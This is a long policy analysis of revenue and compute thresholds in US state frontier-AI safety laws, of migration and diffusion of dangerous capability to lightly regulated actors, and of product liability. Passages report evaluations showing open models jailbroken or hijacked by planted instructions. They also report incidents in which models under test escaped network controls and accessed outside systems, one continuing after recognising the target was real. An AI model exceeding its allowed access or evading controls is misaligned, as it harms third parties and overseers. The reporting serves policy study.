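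The upper tier isn't very strict either. Compared with the lower tier, it makes a developer's precautions more visible and holds the developer to its promises, but none of these states sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales.

### How lawmakers chose the thresholds

The thresholds come from an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It defined those models by the number of operations used to train them and by a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

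Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

These objections call for different remedies. The law should cover more small models if they can be dangerous, and fewer uses of large models if some are harmless. The veto made neither change and left developers of both large and small models without the duties in the bill. Newsom did accept that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

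He then asked a group of experts for advice. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types and compare when each can first be measured, how easily developers can measure it and whether outsiders can check the result.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue or headcount | Before training | Reveals little about the model |
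| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | Ignores how people use the model, and dates quickly |
| The model itself | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know it |

The experts recommend against using compute alone. They say lawmakers who use it should treat it as an easy first filter for developers who may need a closer look. The experts also caution against ordinary measures of company size.

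SB 53 follows the first piece of advice by using compute as its first filter. It does not follow the second, because its next filter is revenue, an ordinary measure of company size, and no official looks more closely at what the model can do.

Lawmakers raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counted as a large developer. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened the law.

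Bradford's theory that incumbents may support costly rules to drive out rivals doesn't explain why the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The biggest AI companies were above both figures, so the change helped only developers with revenue between the two, some of them potential rivals. The biggest companies did gain from the removal of the audits.

New York also changed its threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. The amended Act uses California's revenue threshold to define large developers. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE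 Act*. A laboratory with almost no revenue that spends $150 million on training a model would have owed the full duties under the original test, but is in the lower tier under the new one.

### The review due from 2027

California's lawmakers knew that the thresholds might not last. They included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed". They wrote in another finding that they were waiting to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

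By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely resemble those in the experts' report.

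Under SB 53, the definition of a large frontier developer should cover "well-resourced" developers, so the revenue threshold is meant to measure a developer's capacity. The compute threshold stands in for risk. The law combines proportionality to capacity with proportionality to risk by imposing the full duties only on developers above both thresholds.

The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another law to make them. The European Commission can move faster, since it can designate a model below its compute threshold. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules and will recommend updates from 2028. Illinois's emergency management agency will recommend updates from 2029.

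A fixed compute threshold misses more models as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the number of operations needed to match a model that first took 10^26 is

10^26 / 2^(*t*/16)

after *t* months. It falls to 10^25 in about four and a half years. A developer could then build a model as capable as today's threshold model and be a factor of ten below the line. The threshold would still cover older, less efficient models that had become less capable than unregulated ones.

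The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the experts' draft, accepts that numerical thresholds can become obsolete but defends them because they help keep rules proportionate and narrow. This is a fair defence if someone keeps the thresholds up to date, but SB 53 guarantees only suggestions for updating them.

### Four developers on either side of the thresholds

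Four invented developers show what the thresholds catch and what they miss.

| Developer | Above the compute threshold | Above the revenue threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and $20 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Basic duties, without fines |
| A bank with $50 billion in revenue adapts another company's frontier model | Probably not | Yes | Probably none |
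| An overseas company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights | No | Irrelevant | None |
| A 20-person subsidiary of a group with $50 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Full duties |

The revenue threshold fails most clearly with the laboratory, which could pay for a safety team many times over but falls below it because money from investors isn't revenue. The gap is wider if the laboratory uses its model only internally. The basic report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and only large developers have to tell the state about risks from internal use. The laboratory could therefore use a dangerous model in its own research for years without having to tell anybody, unless there was a critical safety incident.

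The threshold also takes effect late because it depends on the previous year's revenue. If the laboratory's sales jump to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer only in January 2028. Regulators had a similar problem with Silicon Valley Bank, which grew faster than its regulatory requirements did.

The laboratory is unlikely to hold down its revenue to stay in the lower tier. It would lose millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a framework and risking a fairly small fine. Livestock farmers and French employers had more to gain from staying small. So the revenue threshold probably leaves a gap in regulation, but without leading many firms to limit their revenue to fall within it.

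Whether SB 53 places duties on the bank depends on how a court would read the law. Chilson argues that it places none on a company that licenses and customises someone else's model. A reader replied under the article that the statute counts computing power from "the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning" (further training that adapts a model). If the original run counts towards the bank's total, even slight fine-tuning of a frontier model would make the bank a frontier developer.

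Chilson's reading fits California's text better. A company is a frontier developer there only if it has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used", or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. In this case, the original developer used most of the power. New York's law has the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers. Illinois's definition is slightly less clear because it omits the words about who used the power, though the same reading seems natural.

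The bank could therefore remove the safeguards from an open-weight frontier model without taking on any duties under these laws, despite its enormous revenue. Chilson also thinks the law discourages companies outside the AI industry from building their own frontier models. About 9,100 American companies had sales of more than $500 million in 2024, and any of them that trained a frontier model would be subject to the full duties. But Chilson expects nearly all of them to license a model anyway because training one is so expensive. If so, the law will lead few companies to adapt other developers' models instead of training their own, even though it leaves such adaptation unchecked.

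The overseas developer has no obligations under any of the three laws, whatever its revenue, because its model is below the compute threshold. Abolishing the relief for smaller firms wouldn't change that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the real example of DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were below 10^26 operations, although US government tests suggested they were far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (The next section covers how capable such models have become.) A lower compute threshold would legally cover these models. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so being foreign doesn't exempt a company, but collecting a fine from it could still be difficult.

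The thresholds work best against the use of subsidiaries to avoid the rules. A developer's revenue includes that of every company that controls it, is controlled by it or has the same controlling owner, so a large group can't escape the full duties by moving its frontier model into a small company, as Allied Chemical did with its pesticide.

A corporate group might avoid the revenue threshold by using a company that it doesn't control. Suppose the group owns 30% of an independent laboratory, supplies its chips and has priority access to its models. The group's revenue counts only if this arrangement amounts to control, a term the statutes don't define. If the group commissioned the model, a court might decide that the group had "initiated the training" and was itself a frontier developer, but the group could argue that the laboratory used the computing power.

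A corporate group could also try to split the training between subsidiaries. If one used 7 × 10^25 operations and another used 5 × 10^25, only their combined total would cross the threshold. New York and Illinois define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should prevent this. California's SB 53 has no such definition of its own, and it combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly combine their computing power. A court might well reach the same result anyway.

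### Is a start-up's model any safer?

Chilson's main objection is that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", so lawmakers who worry about what powerful models can do have little reason to excuse a developer because of its revenue. Chilson attributes the exemption to political compromise and advises firms to plan for it to disappear. Chilson objects to the inconsistency but does not call for wider rules, because Chilson considers the risks small and the law's costs greater than its benefits for companies of every size.

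A revenue threshold can be defended for harms that grow with the number of users, because revenue roughly tracks use and a company that sells little will cause less of them. But these laws concern weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, where a single user or internal experiment could be enough to cause harm. A developer that gives its model away can also have millions of users and no revenue.

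A better defence is that few developers can reach the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other big laboratories to cross the threshold soon. If most companies that can afford to train such a model also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, the revenue threshold exempts very few of them.

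The high cost of training a frontier model weakens the case for relief. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A safety framework and the tests behind it would add about 1.4% to that bill if they cost $2 million. Few developers that can afford to train a frontier model would therefore need relief from such a cost.

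Supporters of the exemption also worry that imposing duties on everyone would protect incumbents. Chilson concedes that compliance is expensive and that sparing smaller firms might encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. This matters more if the duties become heavier, as they will in Illinois when audits begin. Under SB 53, the cost of chips looks like a much higher barrier than the cost of a framework. The worry about incumbents is a stronger argument against lowering the compute threshold, which would cover developers with far less money.

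### The federal debate in 2026

The argument over a lower threshold has reached the federal level, where proposals in 2026 included the FRONTIER Act. A draft bill attributed to Anthropic set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure and the same as the EU's. David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, objected that it would cover start-ups.

On the assumptions above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a start-up could afford after one good funding round. Sacks is therefore right that start-ups could cross such a threshold. How much this counts against a law depends on what the law requires of them. A duty to report serious incidents would cost a start-up little until it had one to report. A yearly audit could take a large share of its budget, and Bradford's reasoning would justify that only if models of this size were dangerous enough.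 Adding a revenue threshold would answer Sacks's objection, but it would again excuse well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

Anthropic's interests are also relevant, because an established developer that already has a safety framework would lose little from a rule that also bound its smaller rivals, as in Bradford's account of incumbents. But whether Anthropic would gain from the regulation it wants does not affect how safe models trained with 10^25 operations are.

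A federal law could also change the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California's annual review must adopt a federal definition if that fits the Act's purposes. All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, but Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. A weak federal law that overrode the states could therefore leave a wider gap in regulation than the revenue threshold does.

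In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed which companies to cover as one of the design decisions facing California. It also noted that some risks were no longer hypothetical, because models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the law should target certain companies rather than certain models, and identify those companies by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development.

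They argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Developers can improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, or by training a small model on a larger one's output. A law based on the size of one training run has to be updated as these methods change, while a company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI research is likely to be near the frontier whichever methods it uses.

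They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works as a whole. Thieves might steal its research secrets as well as a finished model, and it might use an unreleased model to run its laboratory. Bank regulators likewise examine a bank's management and controls as well as its individual loans. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover security, internal use and governance, but the law applies to a company only if it trains a model above the compute threshold.

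A threshold based on research spending would fix the revenue threshold's worst flaw. It would cover the laboratory with $5 billion from investors as soon as the laboratory began to spend the money, even if it sold and released nothing, but would not cover a bank or hospital group with huge revenue and little AI research. Spending is also a fair measure of capacity, because a company that can spend $1 billion on research can afford a safety team.

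Companies might try to avoid such a threshold by labeling research costs as something else, and outsiders would struggle to check a private firm's figures. Lawmakers would need to count affiliates' spending, as the states do with revenue, and decide how to treat research that a company pays an independent laboratory to do.

The test also wouldn't cover a small team that spends a few thousand dollars making an open-weight model more dangerous, or an overseas developer that cheaply matches last year's best models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits dangers that only the richest laboratories can create. Once others can create the same dangers at low cost, a spending threshold leaves the same gap as a revenue threshold.

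## Whether dangerous AI is moving to lightly regulated actors

Other developers now match the richest laboratories' public models within months, so dangerous AI can reach exempt actors without any migration. This happens through diffusion, in which a capability gets cheaper and spreads whatever the law says. Repealing every AI threshold would remove the reason for migration but would not stop diffusion.

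Diffusion is enough to establish premise 2 of the migration argument, that actors in the lower tier can carry out the dangerous activity. Establishing premise 3 requires evidence of either migration or growth in the lower tier that the lighter duties made possible.

### How far behind the open models are

Most measurements of diffusion concern open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Researchers find a closed model with test scores similar to an open-weight model's and count the months between the two releases.

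Two government bodies have done this in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. In July it assessed a model from another Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI collects its own estimates on a page called *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests.

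| Measured by | Comparison | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models since January, all abilities | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all abilities | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all abilities | About 8 months |
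| *How far behind are open models* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is about two months behind the best American models. CAISI included unpublished tests and estimated a gap of eight months. The LessWrong post found the same pattern, so the shorter estimates may partly reflect how well developers have prepared for public tests.

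It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figure for hacking has fallen from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for all abilities rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026.

A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable, because the best models are improving quickly. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds.

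However, a free model that can break into a poorly secured hospital's network is dangerous even if better models exist. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

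The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. In a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. Premise 2 therefore holds for attacks on easy targets, but open models are still well behind on hard ones.

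### Falling costs

Running these models is cheap. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker can run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

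Training costs have fallen too, though the available figures are less complete. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The size of the model and its training data suggest that the run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 3% of the American states' threshold. At the rate of efficiency gains in the previous section, the cost of matching a given model halves every 16 months, even if chips get no cheaper.

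The official evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't report how many operations went into training the models, so they can't show which ones fall below a legal threshold. Existing thresholds also don't measure the abilities a model can gain after training, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*.

Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, is an example of a well-funded developer with little revenue. According to CAISI, its revenue in 2025 was $105 million. That is far below California's $500 million threshold, but investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, nearly ten times its value when it listed in Hong Kong that January. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and the full duties could first apply to it in January 2029. Until then, Z.ai would be in the lower tier even if it trained a model above the compute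 threshold.

None of this shows that dangerous AI is moving to lightly regulated actors. Z.ai's founders came from a Beijing university, and the company released its first GLM model in March 2021, more than four years before California passed its law. Its models are free to download and cheap to run, which gives customers an obvious reason to choose them.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

The first official American test of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found very weak safeguards. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

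GLM-5.2 did better in some ways. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks, and no publicly available attack hijacked it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Its main weakness appeared when testers gave it tasks without stating a criminal purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a browser.

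The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a bleaker result from the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that are openly malicious. A competent criminal could get around such refusals by leaving out the motive.

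Even good refusals would offer limited protection, because users can remove them from an open-weight model. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can repair their models after release.

A duty to test for dangerous abilities before release might do more good at an open-weight developer than at a closed one, because an open-weight developer cannot recall its model once it is released. But tiers based on revenue tend to put lighter rules on open-weight developers, since a company that gives its model away earns less from it.

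### Whether larger developers are more careful

Lighter duties would do little harm if small developers were careful without being required to be. The best-known comparison of AI companies' safety, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine fairly prominent companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July, and seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators. Mistral, a French company much smaller than Google or Meta, came last, but Alibaba and xAI also scored poorly, and companies in the United States, China and Europe received failing grades. Anthropic came first, ahead of several companies with far larger workforces.

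The grades rest largely on public documents, with a survey to fill in the gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, so some of their low marks may reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice. A small company that takes sensible precautions but has nobody to write about them would also get low marks.

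Written safety frameworks show a similar spread. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a smaller Canadian company. The median was 18%. A developer could score 54% by adopting the best practice of its peers on every point.

Some fairly small companies have written safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the coding start-up Magic alongside Amazon and Microsoft in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, but it is valued at $65 billion, so the cost of writing one can hardly be the reason.

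These comparisons suggest that a company's choices matter more than its size, at least among developers big enough to attract reviewers. They reveal very little about a 20-person firm that modifies somebody else's model, because nobody has graded such firms.

### Attackers who use cheap models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and break in with little human help. Security testers originally built such tools to check their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal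 API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' models.

This sounds like the migration argument coming true, but at least four kinds of actor are involved, and a size threshold affects them differently.

| Actor | Role | What a size threshold changes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Criminal or state-backed user | Nothing, since hacking is already a crime whatever the attacker's size |
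| Someone reselling access illegally | Intermediary | Probably nothing, since the resale already breaks the rules |
| Authors of the attack software | Deployers of other people's models | Possibly their duties, if a law covered such tools |
| Developer of the open model | Developer | Possibly its duties to test the model and reduce risks before release |

Resold access is especially weak evidence that dangerous AI is moving to small developers, because the resold model may well come from a large one. In that case, the customer avoids the large company's checks while still using its product. Requiring that company to detect resellers would help more than extending duties to start-ups.

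Criminals who use open models may be choosing a supplier that can't monitor them. That would be a shift towards weaker safeguards, but not necessarily one caused by the law. They might prefer open models because they are cheaper, or because many developers of closed models voluntarily screen their users. The frontier laws described in the previous section don't require anyone to check buyers, so criminals who prefer open models can't be avoiding a legal check that applies only to large developers.

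The extra harm is real but limited. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect for now. AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as diffusion alone would.

### Sexual images and companion chatbots

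Small operators play a larger part in the market for "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024. Together, the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. In July 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 sites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated that the sites could be earning up to $36 million a year.

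Few of these operators need to train a model from scratch. San Francisco's complaint described sites that relied on open-source image models adapted to make pornography. The operators also depend on large companies for many services. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let customers log in with a Google account. Some sites also used mainstream payment companies.

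The operators are mostly deployers, and many hide their identities. Premise 2 clearly holds, because a handful of people can harm thousands of victims. But size-based relief doesn't keep them in business. The EU's ban on these systems has no exemption for small firms, and an anonymous operator abroad probably didn't choose its size to limit European fines. The main gap is in enforcement. Regulators can find hosts, login services and payment companies much more easily than the operators, and losing those services could hurt a site more than an unpaid fine.

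Large companies can also cause this harm at enormous scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok, the chatbot xAI built into the social network X, produced three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. The group extrapolated the figure from a sample, and not every image showed a real person undressed. Even so, a single well-funded developer had made the ability to create such images available to hundreds of millions of people who would never have searched for a nudify site. A ban limited to small or obscure operators would not have covered Grok.

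Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, come from companies of very different sizes. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the small American firm behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to verify users' ages. Character.AI, a start-up, faced lawsuits from several families, including that of a 14-year-old user who died in 2024. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

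General-purpose chatbots from large companies have led to similar complaints. The parents of a 16-year-old who died sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots' effects on children from companies including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, as well as Character.AI.

Luka and Character.AI are identifiable companies with their own products, so unlike anonymous nudify sites, they would respond to ordinary regulation. Exempting such firms from a duty to check ages or respond to signs of crisis would probably leave a serious gap. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, avoids this by covering operators of any size. Without comparable injury rates, no one can tell from the known cases whether small firms' chatbots are more dangerous for each user.

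### Incidents at the largest developers

The strongest evidence against focusing on small actors comes from two of the biggest AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of the company's teams had noticed an agent getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what was happening.

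The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The causes differed from those at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had given it to them. In one incident, the model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while in another, a newer model stopped.

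Both companies have published safety frameworks and are among the developers that the state laws regulate most heavily. They were also running the tests partly to find out which safeguards their models needed. An accident of this kind requires a very capable model, and large companies have most of those, which is a good reason for a law to concentrate on the most capable developers.

The incidents also complicate the simple division into large and small actors. The environment in Anthropic's tests belonged to Irregular, an outside company that specialises in such evaluations. Neither company had noticed the misconfiguration, and Anthropic doesn't blame Irregular. But a contractor that only tests other companies' models isn't a frontier developer under the state laws, so the safety of its test environment depends on what the developer's contract requires.

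Smaller developers could also have such accidents, and those with less monitoring may never know. Anthropic found its three cases only after a deliberate search, and the two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't detected anything. As models spread, more developers will be able to cause such accidents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

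Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in. The dangerous model came from a company in the highest tier, and a company that would fall below California's revenue threshold supplied part of the defence.

### No documented migration so far

There is no documented case of an AI developer moving abroad, splitting into smaller companies, holding down its revenue or limiting a training run to stay below a safety threshold. No published study appears to have looked for such behaviour systematically, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, and Premise 3 remains untested for AI.

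Ansari is describing a technical trend when writing that capability "migrates" to the stage after training. The word can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the developers needn't be responding to any law. Likewise, many strong open-weight developers are Chinese, but that doesn't show that safety rules drove development to China.

There are good reasons to expect that little dangerous AI has moved to lightly regulated actors so far. California's law has applied for less than a year, and complying with it costs little compared with training a frontier model. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, before the state required any, so for some of them the law added few duties that they could avoid by staying small. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

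The incentive may grow in 2028, when yearly outside audits begin under Illinois's law and a developer approaching $500 million in revenue would save more by staying below that threshold. A duty to check customers would create a different incentive, because it could drive away buyers with something to hide.

### How a study could detect it

The simplest study would look for bunching just below the legal thresholds, as economists did with livestock farms. It would plot the number of new models at each level of training compute, before and after each law took effect. A cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would suggest that developers were avoiding the rules if it appeared only after the law took effect and there was no similar cluster below a number with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of models' training compute.

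This test will be weak for several years because there are so few models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are also imprecise. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, which would make any cluster hard to detect.

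Company registers and accounts could reveal whether developers are splitting up to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. Researchers could list developers with revenue close to the threshold and record changes in ownership, new laboratories and large research contracts before and after the duties began. They could then compare these developers with others well below the threshold. Companies reorganise for many reasons, so internal documents or testimony from former staff would make the case for deliberate avoidance much stronger.

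Neither method would detect dangerous customers switching suppliers. To detect that, researchers would need a rule that takes effect on a known date and applies only to some suppliers. For example, large developers might have to start checking who buys access to their hacking tools, while small ones are exempt. Security companies that investigate attacks could then record which model each attacker used, when they can identify it.

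The researchers would have to count attacks rather than compare shares, as an invented example shows.

| Attacks in a year | Before the duty | After, if it deters attackers | After, if attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using models covered by the duty | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| Using exempt models | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Share using exempt models | 30% | 50% | 70% |

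The exempt models' share rises in both cases. In the first, the duty has prevented 400 attacks and nobody has switched to an exempt model. In the second, the duty has prevented none, because those 400 attacks have moved to exempt models. A report that half of all attackers now use exempt models therefore would not show whether the law had worked.

Diffusion would still distort the count, because use of exempt models might have grown without the law. Researchers could estimate that growth from harmless work that needs similar skills, such as ordinary programming, since honest programmers have little reason to avoid an identity check. Suppose the number of programming tasks done with exempt models rises by 40% over the same period. Attacks using those models would then have risen from 300 to 420 anyway. If the actual number is 700, the remaining 280 are the estimate of migration:

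700 − (300 × 1.4) = 280.

The estimate depends on attackers and programmers responding in the same way to new models and lower prices. Researchers could check this by comparing the two groups' trends in the years before the duty began. They would also want to see attacks shift around when the duty began, rather than when a strong open model came out or a large company tightened its own safeguards. They would need to analyze attacks separately when nobody can identify the model used, because criminals who run a model on their own computers leave fewer traces than customers of an online service.

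To show that the law had raised total harm, the researchers would need to know how much damage each attack did, as well as how many attackers switched to exempt models. If exempt models are less capable, 700 attacks using them might do less damage than the 400 that moved would have done with better models. Or the attackers might make up for the weaker models by trying more often. To test the conclusion of the migration argument, the study would have to compare total damage under the tiered duty with the estimated damage if the same duty had covered everyone.

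## Ways to relieve small firms without leaving a gap

Lighter safety duties leave no gap if another law already deals with the danger well enough, but the fourth premise of the migration argument is that no other law does. Laws on defective products, misleading sales and crime apply even to a firm with one employee, but they mostly take effect after somebody gets hurt, and they work badly against sellers who are poor, anonymous or abroad. Kaplow adds that a small business is usually exempt from many rules at once, so lawmakers who rely on another law to cover a danger need to check that it doesn't exempt small firms too.

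### Product liability

The EU has revised its law on defective products to cover software, including AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer is liable if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and caused the injury. Small manufacturers owe the same compensation as large ones and can't limit it by contract. The rules cover products first supplied after 8 December 2026.

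The directive makes one concession to small software firms, and it doesn't reduce what victims can claim. Normally, a manufacturer that compensates a victim can try to recover the money from the maker of a faulty part. It can't if the part is software from a firm with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, and the manufacturer waived that right by contract. Suppose a telehealth company signs such a waiver and builds a small firm's dosing software into its app, and a wrong dose causes €300,000 of harm. The patient can sue either firm for the full amount. If the telehealth company pays, it can't recover the money from the small firm, so it has a reason to check the software before using it. This partly solves the judgment-proof problem, although the small firm now has less to lose from a mistake.

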